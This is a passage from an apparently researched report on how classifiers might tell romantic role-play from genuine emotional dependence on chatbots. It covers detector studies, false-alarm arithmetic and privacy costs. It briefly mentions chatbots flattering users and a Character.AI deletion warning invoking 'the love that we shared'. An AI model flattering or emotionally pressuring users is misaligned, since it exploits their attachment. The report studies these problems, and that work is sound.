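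No plot requires a user to be distressed when a chatbot is unavailable or its model changes, but that distress can come from losing a work tool as well as from losing a companion. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's main model in August 2025, many users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 of their posts. About 27% expressed a relational attachment, such as companionship, and 13% expressed what the researchers call instrumental dependency, in which the model had become part of someone's work. About 6.3% expressed both. One creative professional wrote, "I used the 4o model as my partner in my creative business", and was upset about the damage to the business. A classifier that searched for "partner" alongside signs of distress would wrongly group this person with users grieving a companion.

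Among the other comments in *The GPT-4o Shock*, one user had "cried all morning" and another found the new model's reasoning worse, but both wanted the old model back. One Character.AI user complained that a favourite character, once adventurous and magical, had become passive and forgetful. That complaint could come from someone who missed the story or someone who loved the character. The product's own wording may also prompt talk of loss. Shen and colleagues quote Character.AI's account-deletion warning, which listed "the love that we shared" among the things users would lose.

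Preferring the model to people comes closest to the definition of overreliance, because it concerns the rest of the user's life. One person in Kieserman's Reddit sample feared never finding "a partner as perfect as my chatbot was". But people say similar things after a bad date and may go on another the following week. Another user could manage when with friends or family but turned to chatbots because friends and family couldn't always be there. That person was lonely at times but still had people to see. Actions, such as cancelling a visit or leaving a sister's calls unanswered, are better evidence than a stated preference, especially if the user mentions them in passing and not while talking to a character.

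### One message, one conversation or many weeks

Some of these signs are visible in a single sentence, while others take a month to appear. The table orders them by how much of the conversation history a model would need to detect them.

| Record needed | Authorship | Attachment |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Third-person narration, an editing request, a mention of outside readers | An endearment to the assistant, a personal disclosure, an exclusivity claim |
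| One conversation | An agreed premise, a plot that moves, corrections from outside the story | Disclosures that no longer fit the plot, a stalled story, repeated requests for reassurance |
| Many weeks | Drafts that develop, a cast that returns, a project that ends | Failed attempts to stop, distress when the chatbot is unavailable, friends who disappear from the conversation |

Single messages are the easiest signal to classify at scale, but they are also the easiest to misread. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used a language model to check each message against 28 descriptions, giving it only the three preceding messages as context. It took many rounds of revision to get the model to distinguish role-play from what users actually meant. On a sample of messages, agreement was 0.61 among human annotators and 0.57 between the model and the human majority, on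 a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Those figures cover all 28 descriptions, so they don't show how much of the disagreement was about role-play. But neither the annotators nor the model would have seen a premise agreed two hundred messages earlier.

Reading a whole conversation shows how the story changes. It may gain scenes and characters, or it may shrink to two people talking in a room. Length alone is an ambiguous signal, since a good love scene can also be long. In the same 19 users' logs, a message expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. Romance may have kept these users talking, or long conversations may have given romance more time to develop.

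Addiction researchers look for patterns that take weeks to observe, including relapse after an attempt to cut down, withdrawal (bad feelings when the person can't use the chatbot) and conflict with work or school. One user in the study by Shen and colleagues wrote, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it." Among entries that reported any symptom, relapse appeared in 23% of those about escapist role-play and 22% of those about companionship. Repeated failure to stop is therefore useful evidence of dependence, but it doesn't help show whether the user depends on a companion or on a story.

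Carrying memory across conversations can also be a misleading signal. Some of the 19 users devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next and to check that it was still the same one. A novelist may also paste a summary into each new chat, so that the model has details such as a character's limp. The two habits look alike in a log until someone reads the pasted text to see what it is for. Finding any of these patterns also requires keeping months of intimate conversation, which reduces users' privacy.

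### Sorting by hand before detecting by machine

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, turned many of these signs into definitions and tested whether language models could apply them. For the study, 130 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated 155 transcripts. Before anyone looked for overreliance, the lead authors removed by hand 41 transcripts that consisted solely of role-played storytelling, because someone who adopts a persona or voices a character isn't necessarily expressing their own state. They gave no figure for how well they agreed on which transcripts to remove.

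That left 114 transcripts from 110 people. The team had used earlier research to list 14 behaviours related to overreliance. Some are mild, such as sharing one's private life or trusting the AI's personal advice. Others are closer to what people usually mean by dependence, such as claiming that only the AI understands, needing other people less, or returning compulsively after trying to stop. A separate list covered 35 relational harms, meaning bad outcomes that arose within or through the relationship with the AI, from sadness to divorce.

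Three to five annotators coded each transcript turn by turn, and the team kept the labels that a majority supported. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The median was 0.73 for the overreliance behaviours and 0.78 for the harms that occurred often enough to calculate it. Compulsive return had the lowest value, 0.53, and annotators confirmed only one instance of it.

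At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), and at least one relational harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm, so 63.2% is not the share of users who were dependent. Sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion made up 62% of instances. Only 9.8% of the users' turns contained any of the behaviours, and five transcripts accounted for 61% of those turns. Explicit statements that the AI had reduced someone's need for other people appeared five times.

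The broadest category is also the easiest to confuse with play. Annotators found users treating the AI as a genuine companion in 58 transcripts. The definition covers affection for the AI and the belief that it has experiences, and excludes "clearly bounded roleplay". As an example, the researchers describe a user who asked the AI for a story about its "life as a spy" and offered to listen to its experiences. They interpret this as treating the AI as though it had lived. But the user asked for a story, and a spy is the kind of character people invent for Character.AI. Asking a fictional spy about past missions is a normal way to play. The annotators coded each turn in context, so the rest of the transcript may have justified the label. The description alone doesn't establish whether the role-play had clear boundaries, so the user could be a lonely person befriending a machine or someone enjoying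 a spy story.

For the automated test, the team prompted three openly available models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) to decide whether a turn showed a given behaviour. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only if both are high. A detector passed if it scored at least 0.70 on the behaviour itself and at least 0.80 on average across the turns with and without it. Detectors for 12 of the 14 behaviours passed. Exclusivity claims scored 0.96, while treating the AI as a genuine companion barely passed at 0.70. The detectors found no instances of the two rarest behaviours, compulsive return and needing others less, which are arguably also the most telling.

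Several features of the test make these scores higher than a working product could achieve. A behaviour passed if any of 24 combinations of model and prompting method cleared the threshold. The detectors could also use up to five turns after the one being classified, which an assistant doesn't have when it replies. The test sets contained one positive turn for every four negative ones, an artificial ratio that let the researchers compare common behaviours with rare ones. In the actual transcripts, about 1 user turn in 28 treated the AI as a genuine companion, and about 1 in 800 made an exclusivity claim. The researchers warn that precision would differ at those natural rates, and rarer behaviours generally produce more false alarms for each true case.

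For separating fiction from dependence, the detectors' scores matter less than the fact that people removed the pure fiction before the detectors processed anything. The paper reports no test on the 41 discarded stories. Such a test would have shown how often the detectors mistake a character's longing for a user's. A deployed system would have to separate such stories from everything else itself.

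The sorting was also incomplete, and probably had to be. Among the 12 people whose transcripts contained relational harm, one spent the conversation acting out a fictional breakup with an ex called Jennifer, and another flirted in an imagined scenario. A third, whom the researchers call P1, treated a character called Alaric as a romantic partner. Alaric made her tea in role-play, and during two such scenes she disclosed real pain, once asking, apparently in earnest, "Why do I keep feeling this bad?" Removing every transcript that contained a story would have removed hers too.

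By excluding pure storytelling, the study also excluded people who depend on the storytelling. If one of the 41 users was skipping classes to continue a story, the study had no way to count it. This made sense for a study of reliance on a companion, but a company that copied the procedure and exempted all role-play from monitoring would miss the compulsive storytellers whom Shen and colleagues describe.

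### A scene that drifts

The following invented conversation shows how the signals combine. The user plays Inês, and the model plays the courier and stays in character throughout. The table describes the user's ten messages and how each should change the two estimates.

| | The user's message | Fictional frame | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes a scene in Lisbon in 1942, with a courier whose boat leaves at midnight. | Almost certain. | No evidence. |
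| 2 | Says as Inês, "Don't leave me tonight." | No change, since the line fits the premise. | No change. |
| 3 | Asks in brackets for a courier who is less polite and more frightened. | Stronger, because the user is directing. | No change. |
| 4 | Says as Inês that nobody has listened to her like this since her mother died. | No change. It is plausible backstory. | Up very slightly, in case the loss is the user's own. |
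| 5 | Says as Inês that she muted herself on a video call this morning so that she could cry. | Weaker, since nobody in 1942 had video calls. | Up slightly. A bad morning isn't dependence. |
| 6 | Tells the courier to forget the boat and just talk. | A little weaker. The plot has stopped, as it often does in love scenes. | Little change. |
| 7 | Writes in brackets, "Sorry, that was me, not her. Bad week." | Stronger overall, although message 5 was real. The user can still tell the two apart. | Some emotional reliance, with no sign of harm. |
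| 8 | Writes, without brackets, "You're the only one I tell now. I've stopped picking up when my sister rings." | Doubtful for this message. The story has no sister. | Up sharply, because the user may have withdrawn from a real person. |
| 9 | Asks whether the model will remember this tomorrow, because last time it forgot and the user couldn't sleep. | Absent here. The user is addressing the software. | Up again, with distress, lost sleep and an earlier episode. |
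| 10 | Has Inês hide the courier's coat so that he misses the boat. | Strong again. | No change. |

By the end, the user is writing fiction and may also be dependent. Message 10 is good storytelling, so a classifier that processed only the latest message would miss the possible dependence. Averaging across the conversation would be nearly as bad, because most of the messages belong to the scene and would dilute the two that don't. The estimate of dependence should stay at its level after message 9 until relevant evidence changes it, such as news that the sister has been round for dinner.

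It shouldn't reach certainty, though. The user might have stopped answering the sister because of a quarrel over money, and one sleepless night could have had several causes. If the courier had just begged Inês to confide in nobody else, message 8 might partly be a reply to him, which would make it weaker evidence about the user.

If the user had proposed in message 1 a story about a lonely office worker who plays wartime romances with a chatbot, the video call, the bracketed apology, the sister and the sleepless night could all belong to the office worker. Messages 2 to 10 could then be identical, and none of them would be much evidence that the user was dependent.

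## How existing detectors treat fiction, and why rare cases defeat them

Nguyen and colleagues removed pure stories by hand, which a company couldn't do for millions of conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules that let a language model set stories aside automatically. These rules work well for a novelist's manuscript but don't settle how to treat role-play. Dependent users are so rare that even a detector that handled fiction perfectly would produce more false alarms than true ones if it wrongly flagged a small share of other users.

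### OpenAI's rule for requested stories

The detector with the fullest public documentation is EmoClassifiersV1, which OpenAI built for a joint study with the MIT Media Lab. It consists of 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to label a message or conversation by answering one written question. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) applied the classifiers to more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and to conversations from a randomised trial.

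Five of the classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues or potential dependence. Of the twenty narrower classifiers, twelve concern the user's messages, six the chatbot's, and two an exchange between them. For instance, "Prefer Chatbot" checks whether the user would rather discuss emotions with the chatbot than with people, and "Pet Name" checks whether the chatbot has used a word like "honey" or "baby". To save computation, the system runs a narrow classifier only if a related broad one returns yes. Otherwise it records a no for the narrow one.

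All 25 detectors share a template with general instructions, including one on fiction. When a user asks for help writing a fictional story, "the story itself should not be considered in your classification". A similar instruction excludes requests for images.

The rule suits the wartime Lisbon manuscript. "Don't leave me tonight" is part of the story, so the classifier should ignore it. If the novelist adds below the chapter that nobody else ever listens to them, that remark still counts, as it should, because the rule excludes only the story.

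The rule gives no clear answer for the played scene, because a user who types the line as Inês hasn't asked for help writing anything. One model might extend the rule to role-play and another might take the line as the user's own, and the wording supports either reading. Some of the narrow questions make it more likely that a model will mistake the fiction for a real exchange. "Relationship Title" covers accepting or asking for a title such as girlfriend or husband, so a courier who proposes to Inês could trigger it. "Demands" covers neediness or clinginess in the chatbot's messages, which many creators of Character.AI bots write into their characters on purpose. The instructions for "Desire for Feelings" specify that "you" refers to the assistant, so if Inês tells the courier that she wishes he felt something for her, a model that follows them will treat this as a wish about the software.

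The rule could also hide a problem. If someone requests one story after another for twelve hours, classifiers that ignore the stories have very little text left to assess. The "Fear of Addiction" classifier might catch this person, but only if the person mentioned the fear outside the story and one of the broad classifiers had already returned a yes.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples, and they present the results as descriptive statistics, not as precise judgements of individual conversations. The statistics do seem to measure something, because among roughly 400 people who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. That supports comparisons between groups, where some of the errors cancel out, but not conclusions about one person. Most heavy users almost never triggered most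 of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Such a user might treat the chatbot as a companion or might role-play romances every night. The researchers couldn't check which, because they kept only the labels, to protect privacy. Their 3 million conversations were also transcripts of speech, which lack the asterisks and brackets that role-players type.

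### Anthropic's filter for content creation

Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations first removed content creation with a separate filter. *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) includes the full prompt, which has a small Claude model judge whether the main purpose of a conversation is to generate content, "possibly for sharing elsewhere", rather than to converse or get advice. "Generating non-interactive fictional stories" counts as content creation, but "engaging in interactive sexual role-play" does not. Anthropic reasoned that people who generate content are using Claude as a tool, not as a conversational partner.

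This rule is clearer than OpenAI's because it mentions role-play. It removes the Lisbon manuscript and keeps the played scene. But because it only separates interactive from non-interactive writing, it leaves the fictional scene with Inês grouped with the sincere midnight conversations with Tom, the long-standing companion.

A second prompt sorts that pool into categories, and a conversation can belong to several. Romantic role-play covers expressions of romantic affection or love, and the prompt lists "being in a relationship" as an example. Companionship covers users who seek friendship, relief from loneliness or emotional connection from the assistant "or a character played by the AI assistant". Tom's user could reasonably receive both labels. Anthropic was right to allow this, since playing with a character doesn't rule out wanting company from it. But neither label shows whether the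 user means what they type.

Three people labelled 100 conversations to check the prompts. Claude agreed with them 93.9% of the time about content creation and 84.3% of the time about the type of conversation. These are good results for a survey of how people use Claude, but they are weak evidence that the prompts work on love scenes, because romantic or sexual role-play is so rare on Claude that a set of 100 conversations could easily contain none. In every category except sexual role-play, Claude also labelled most conversations as interpersonal advice. Many romantic role-plays may have included talk about real relationships, or Claude may have applied the advice label too freely.

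Claude.ai runs a classifier on active conversations that, according to Anthropic, flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. Either kind of flag brings up a banner with helpline details, so a novelist writing about a suicide will see it too. The company can accept many false positives because the banner only briefly distracts the novelist, while missing a real case could result in a death. A detector for romantic dependence could accept fewer false positives if its flags led to anything more disruptive, such as interrupting the scene.

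OpenAI's October 2025 account of how it measures emotional reliance in ChatGPT gives no rule for stories, so it is unclear whether attachment expressed by a character counts as the user's reliance.

### How long conversations collect false alarms

Role-play can run to hundreds of messages, and length alone can make a detector unreliable. When EmoClassifiersV1 checks messages one at a time, one positive result flags the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 message in 100 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N messages is 1 − 0.99^N. That is about 10% for 10 messages, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300, so almost every long romantic role-play would be flagged.

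Phang and colleagues offer a correction. Let N be the number of messages checked, m the number flagged, and K the length of a standard conversation. The adjusted score is

1 − C(N−m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score is the probability that K messages drawn at random would include at least one flagged message. If the conversation is shorter than K, the score is simply 1 for any flag and 0 for none.

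For example, if K = 3 and one message in a six-message conversation is flagged, there are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to draw three messages, and C(5, 3) = 10 of these avoid the flagged one. The score is 1 − 10/20, or 0.5. The table gives other cases.

| Messages (N) | Flagged (m) | Adjusted score, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.89 |

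When the researchers applied the correction to their trial, the overall pattern stayed much the same, although the heaviest users scored relatively lower. They reported the unadjusted scores elsewhere because those are easier to interpret. For the 3 million ChatGPT conversations, they had the model judge each conversation in a single query rather than check each message separately.

The correction works for scattered, random errors, but mistakes about fiction tend to cluster, because a model that confuses Inês with the user will probably misclassify many of her lines. In the last row of the table, the model has wrongly flagged half of a 20-message scene, and the adjusted score is still 0.89.

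The correction can also hide real evidence. In the drifting Lisbon scene from the previous section, two of the user's ten messages suggested dependence, one about ignoring the sister's calls and one about losing sleep. With K = 3, they give a score of 0.53. In a 200-message scene, the same two messages would give a score of only 0.03.

Checking a conversation repeatedly causes similar problems. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) had Claude write 30 dialogues of 20 messages each. Ten showed a parasocial relationship developing, ten showed a chatbot flattering the user without such a relationship, and ten showed neither. After every message, a Claude model judged the conversation so far five times, for a total of 100 judgements per dialogue.

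When one positive judgement out of five was enough to block a conversation, the system caught all ten parasocial dialogues but also blocked nine of the flattering ones and three of the neutral ones. Requiring a majority of positive judgements reduced the false alarms to six, all in the flattering dialogues. When all five had to be positive, the system had no false alarms and still caught every parasocial dialogue, usually within the first three messages.

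Unanimity helps because random slips rarely happen five times in a row. It wouldn't help much if the model misunderstood the premise, since it could make the same mistake all five times. The test couldn't reveal this problem because none of the 30 dialogues was fiction. The system blocked one dialogue after its opening message, which included "You're the only source I trust now", a line that an agent in a spy story might well say to a contact.

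### Why most alarms would be false

Two figures describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of dependent users it flags. Specificity is the share of other users it does not flag. The share of its flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of screened users who are dependent.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and a company uses it to screen a million people. For the base rate, take the 0.15% of weekly users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show potentially heightened attachment. That makes 1,500 people, of whom the detector flags 1,350 and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. Of the 11,335 people flagged, only 1,350 are true cases. This share, the positive predictive value, is 11.9%. In general,

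positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

About seven out of eight alarms would be false. The detector would wrongly flag about 8 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025.

OpenAI makes the same point about medical tests. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The example detector would flag 1.13% of users, more than seven times the 0.15% that OpenAI reported, so the company's own measurement must be better than this detector or corrected for errors. But the 0.15% is an estimate of heightened attachment. If only some of those users are dependent, dependence is even rarer, and a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false.

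For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 740 users who aren't dependent. Even if it made no false alarms in testing, testers would need about 2,200 conversations with such users to be 95% confident that its false alarm rate was that low. Rath and colleagues had 20. Making no false alarms in 20 conversations is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 14%.

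High scores on a balanced test can therefore be misleading. For example, an exclusivity detector scored 0.96 in Nguyen and colleagues' test, which had four negatives for every positive. If its precision and recall were both 96%, it wrongly flagged 1% of the negatives. At the natural rate of about 1 positive in 800 messages, the same error rates would give a precision of about 11%. The detector might do somewhat better in practice, since the researchers had chosen half of the negatives to be difficult.

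Screening people every week adds false alarms. A user who isn't dependent and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week would have a 41% chance of at least one in a year, if the weeks were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since someone who writes romances might be flagged every month and someone who writes about recipes might never be flagged.

A company could raise the base rate by screening only people who have romantic conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of the million do, and that 10% of these, or 1,000 people, are dependent. The detector now flags 900 dependent users and 90 others, so 91% of its alarms are true.

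This is too optimistic, because the specificity is unlikely to stay at 99%. Most of the million users were easy to rule out because they were asking about spreadsheets or dinner. Everyone in the smaller group writes about love, and those who aren't dependent include novelists, role-players and people with happy, harmless companions. The table shows the results if the detector wrongly flags a larger share of these non-dependent users.

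| People screened | Base rate | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 users | 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 10,000 with romantic conversations | 10% | 99% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 10,000 with romantic conversations | 10% | 90% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 10,000 with romantic conversations | 10% | 80% | 900 | 1,800 | 33% |

Screening only users with romantic conversations also misses some dependent users. If the million users include 1,500 who are dependent, and 500 of those have no romantic conversations, the company never screens those 500. The detector finds 900 of the other 1,000, so its sensitivity across all 1,500 is 60% rather than 90%. The unscreened users could include people who depend on a chatbot coach or on adventure stories.

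### Estimating the frame and the dependence separately

OpenAI's rule, Anthropic's filter and the hand-sorting by Nguyen and colleagues all set some fiction aside and look for attachment in what remains. Doing this in a safety system would lower its sensitivity. If the system exempted a fifth of dependent users because they were also writing fiction, a detector with 90% sensitivity would find only 72% of all dependent users.

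A detector could instead work in two stages, without discarding any messages in between. The first stage would estimate how likely it is that the user is speaking as themselves in each message. It would start from the agreed premise and update the estimate when the user wrote out of character or mentioned something that didn't fit the plot. The second stage would estimate dependence from all the messages, giving more weight to those that were probably sincere. It would also use evidence that doesn't depend on whether the user is in character, such as chatting for 19 hours in a day.

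Suppose the message "I've stopped picking up when my sister rings" is ten times as likely to come from a dependent user as from anyone else if the words are the user's own, and equally likely to come from either if they are a character's line. When the frame stage gives a 20% chance that the words are the user's own, the message multiplies the odds of dependence by about 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8. When the chance is 90%, it multiplies them by 9.1.

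The estimate still depends on the base rate. In a group where 10% of people are dependent, the message would raise the estimated probability of dependence to 24% if it was probably fiction and to 50% if it was probably sincere. Among all users of a general assistant, where the base rate is 0.15%, even the probably sincere message would raise it only to 1.3%. Dependence would become more likely than not only after three messages of that strength, each providing independent evidence.

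The result is two estimates, which can represent all four combinations of fiction and dependence. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend evaluating behaviours such as exclusivity and deference to the AI's judgement separately, rather than merging them into one overreliance score, because they think different mechanisms produce these behaviours.

The frame stage would fail most easily when a conversation changed after it began. A classifier limited to the opening exchanges, like the one Gupta and colleagues used, would miss the message about the sister. They also tried a simpler method, searching their conversations for the words "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene", and found one of them in 35%, almost the same share that the language model labelled as fiction. But "script" often refers to computer code, and many requests for stories contain none of the four words, so the totals could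 match even if the two methods picked out different conversations.

Models may also lose track of who is speaking. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could identify the speaker in a dialogue from its context. People were right 90.8% of the time, and the models were clearly less accurate. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but role-play with a chatbot adds a harder problem. The system has a record of which account typed a line, but it must determine whether the user was speaking for Inês or for themselves. Sometimes the user hasn't decided, so the frame stage has no correct answer to find.

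The dependence stage can mistake a need for a tool for a need for a companion. The EmoClassifiersV1 question about distress when the chatbot is unavailable also counts frustration when the chatbot is "otherwise failing to serve the user's purpose", which could include a user who has a deadline during an outage. The stage can also mistake the chatbot's behaviour for the user's condition. In the study by Rath and colleagues, the evaluator blocked conversations because the chatbot was flattering. The strongest evidence of dependence, such as repeated attempts to stop, may never appear in the text.

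The two stages also wouldn't fail independently. Both would probably rely on similar language models and the same text, so a misunderstood premise could distort both estimates. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a false positive is itself harmful if it leads a system to disrupt a relationship the user finds supportive. They want stronger evidence for more intrusive responses, and they don't think automated detection alone should justify a high-stakes response.

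### The missing benchmark

Searches of research preprints and the web up to December 2026 found no benchmark that directly tests how well a model can tell romantic fiction from sincere attachment when the two are expressed in similar words. Nguyen and colleagues also knew of no established benchmark for detecting the behaviours they studied.

The closest tests evaluate companionship, not a model's ability to recognise fiction. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) evaluates companionship behaviour in conversations between people and AI. *CompanionBench* (2026) scores how well a chatbot provides companionship in Chinese and English, and tries to separate the substance of its replies from their warmth. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, even though they were the most immersive. A model could improve its ranking by giving better replies, without getting any better at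 working out whether the user was playing a part.

For people who write love stories, the 99% specificity in the calculations above is only an assumption until a detector is tested on them directly. The real figure for them could be closer to 80%, and a company that tested its detector mainly on ordinary conversations wouldn't find out.

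## What the inference costs in privacy

A company could improve its detector with more evidence, but the most useful evidence is also the most intimate. To detect that a user has tried and failed to stop using the chatbot, or no longer mentions friends, a system has to keep conversations for weeks, link them to one person and draw conclusions about that person's loneliness, mental health and perhaps sexuality.

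Nguyen and colleagues argue that detection needs these long histories because a supportive reply may be harmless by itself and become a problem only when many such replies encourage someone to withdraw from other people. Most users don't have histories that long. Among the 63 participants whose exports had usable timestamps, the average history spanned 92 days, but the median was about two and a half hours. The most useful evidence for detection therefore comes from a minority of long-term users, who could also be harmed most if somebody else read it.

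To infer whether a user is emotionally dependent, the company collects and keeps their conversations. It also creates a sensitive record that the user never typed, such as "probably dependent", which someone may later use or disclose. People who know about the system may stop writing intimate fiction, even if the system would never have flagged them.

### What a model can infer from ordinary chats

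People reveal things about themselves by how they write as well as what they say. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 a 12-item questionnaire about close relationships. It measured attachment anxiety, which includes fear of abandonment and a need for reassurance, and attachment avoidance, which is discomfort with closeness. They then used software to analyse 19,930 short messages from the 105 participants who had supplied usable chat histories. The software measured 80 features of each person's language, such as the share of emotional words, and the researchers compared the averages with the questionnaire scores.

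Users with more attachment anxiety used more emotional words (a correlation of 0.31), more words like "I" and "me" (0.28) and more language about the future (0.28). Attachment avoidance had no reliable association with any of the language features. In a sample of 100 messages from highly anxious users, one read, "Can you please love me?", but 59 asked for technical or homework help.

A correlation of 0.31 is too weak to classify an individual. If both measures follow a bell curve, guessing that a person with above-average use of emotional words also has above-average attachment anxiety would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers stress that they found differences between groups. Role-play would make individual guesses worse, since anyone typing Inês's lines will use "I", "love" and "hurt" constantly. But a stronger model with more text might do better,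 and deleting names from messages wouldn't protect users, because the inference relies on habits that are hard to change, such as how often they say "I".

Other traits are easier to infer. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, religion or similar details, then used a language model to infer three traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Most of the evidence for country and gender was in the first 5% of a history.

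The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model associated technical subjects with men and fluent English with Americans, so it misclassified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as people from elsewhere, often the US or Britain. It didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A dependence detector could make similar mistakes, such as classifying people as lonely because they write tender scenes late at night, and these would repeatedly affect the same kinds of people.

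Even one conversation can reveal sensitive personal information. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, built 240 user profiles from a US health survey and had a Claude model play each person in a chat about their troubles, with instructions to treat personal information as private and not volunteer it. A separate model then tried to recover 21 attributes from each chat. It could infer between 33% and 41% of a profile, and for the attributes it attempted, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental-health attribute, and longer chats didn't expose noticeably more. The conversations were synthetic and all concerned mental health, so real love scenes might expose less information or different information.

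### Why a label adds something to the text

The provider already has the text that a classifier would process. In the drifting Lisbon scene, the user told the software about the sister and the sleepless night, and the model had to interpret those words to reply. A classifier that also processes them might therefore appear to add no privacy harm.

A label such as "probably dependent" is an inference, and it can contain information that the user never gave. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stored facts, which a system extracts from what someone wrote, from inferences, which go beyond what they wrote. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, and a model can infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health.

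A label is also much easier to use than a transcript. An employee with access to the right database could list everyone marked as dependent in seconds, while nobody is going to read a million people's love scenes. The label may remain after the user deletes the chat, which was the only evidence of whether the label described the user or Inês.

Many of the labels would also be wrong. If a company stored the results of the earlier example, in which a detector screened a million people, almost 10,000 of them would have a record of a psychological problem that they didn't have and that wasn't in the original text.

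Chatbots already create records of this sort. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved to memory, using data donated by 80 people. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something. A language model classified 52% as containing psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure. It classified 7% as containing data that EU law treats as especially sensitive, although OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. More than half of the participants had at least one such entry. These percentages are approximate, because the model agreed with human annotators only about 74% of the time on the legal categories. Most of the entries (84%) were firmly grounded in what the user had written.

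The objection has some support from users. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own histories, and they usually reacted with curiosity. Participants were generally comfortable with the provider making and using inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps having them. Most still found at least one inference that bothered them because it misrepresented them or was something they didn't want the system to know. The study was small and wasn't about romance, but it suggests that a guess the model uses for one reply and then discards would trouble people less than a label the company keeps and shares.

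### Where logs and labels can end up

Companies don't fully control how long they keep conversations. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, as part of a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. The order covered most consumer accounts, and OpenAI had to keep saving new data until late September. Someone who wrote an explicit love scene that June and deleted it the same night could reasonably have expected it to be erased soon, but OpenAI had to keep it.

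In November 2025 the same court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026, relying partly on the removal of identifiers and on a protective order that restricts who may see the logs. These safeguards are real, but removing names protects users less than it appears to, since Zaman and Garimella could still infer a good deal from edited histories. They worked with each person's whole history, and a scattered sample would reveal less about any one user. Even so, a friend may be able to recognise a marriage from a single conversation about it.

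Labels can also become evidence. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide filed *Raine v. OpenAI*. They alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content, and argued that the company therefore knew of the danger and failed to act. A divorcing spouse or an insurer might want a record of emotional dependence for less sympathetic reasons. Deleting labels quickly protects users from this exposure, but it can also protect a company from having to explain what it knew.

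Advertising is a more routine use. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced advertisements personalised to the conversation. A company could also use the label it needs to protect dependent users to exploit them. If it knew which users were most attached to a companion, it could raise the price or put up a paywall when a user most wanted reassurance. Wang, Li and colleagues warn about the paywall, though they don't report that any company does this.

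### Writers who hold back

People may change what they write if they think a system is judging them. In 2013, after revelations about government surveillance, PEN America surveyed more than 500 American writers, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. The figure doesn't transfer directly to chatbots, because the survey concerned governments and the writers who answered may have been the most worried ones. But chatbot users seem likely to hold back in the same way, especially when writing intimate fiction. A married man might use a story to find out whether he is attracted to men. Someone else might write about an abusive relationship from the point of view of the person who stayed. Neither would want a company to record a conclusion about them, even if it meant to help.

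Some users would adapt instead of stopping. A user who learned that sincere remarks were flagged could attribute them to Inês, which would make the detector less accurate for everyone. Others might switch to a model they could download and run on their own computer, where they would have more privacy but nobody to notice if they came to harm.

### What European law treats as sensitive
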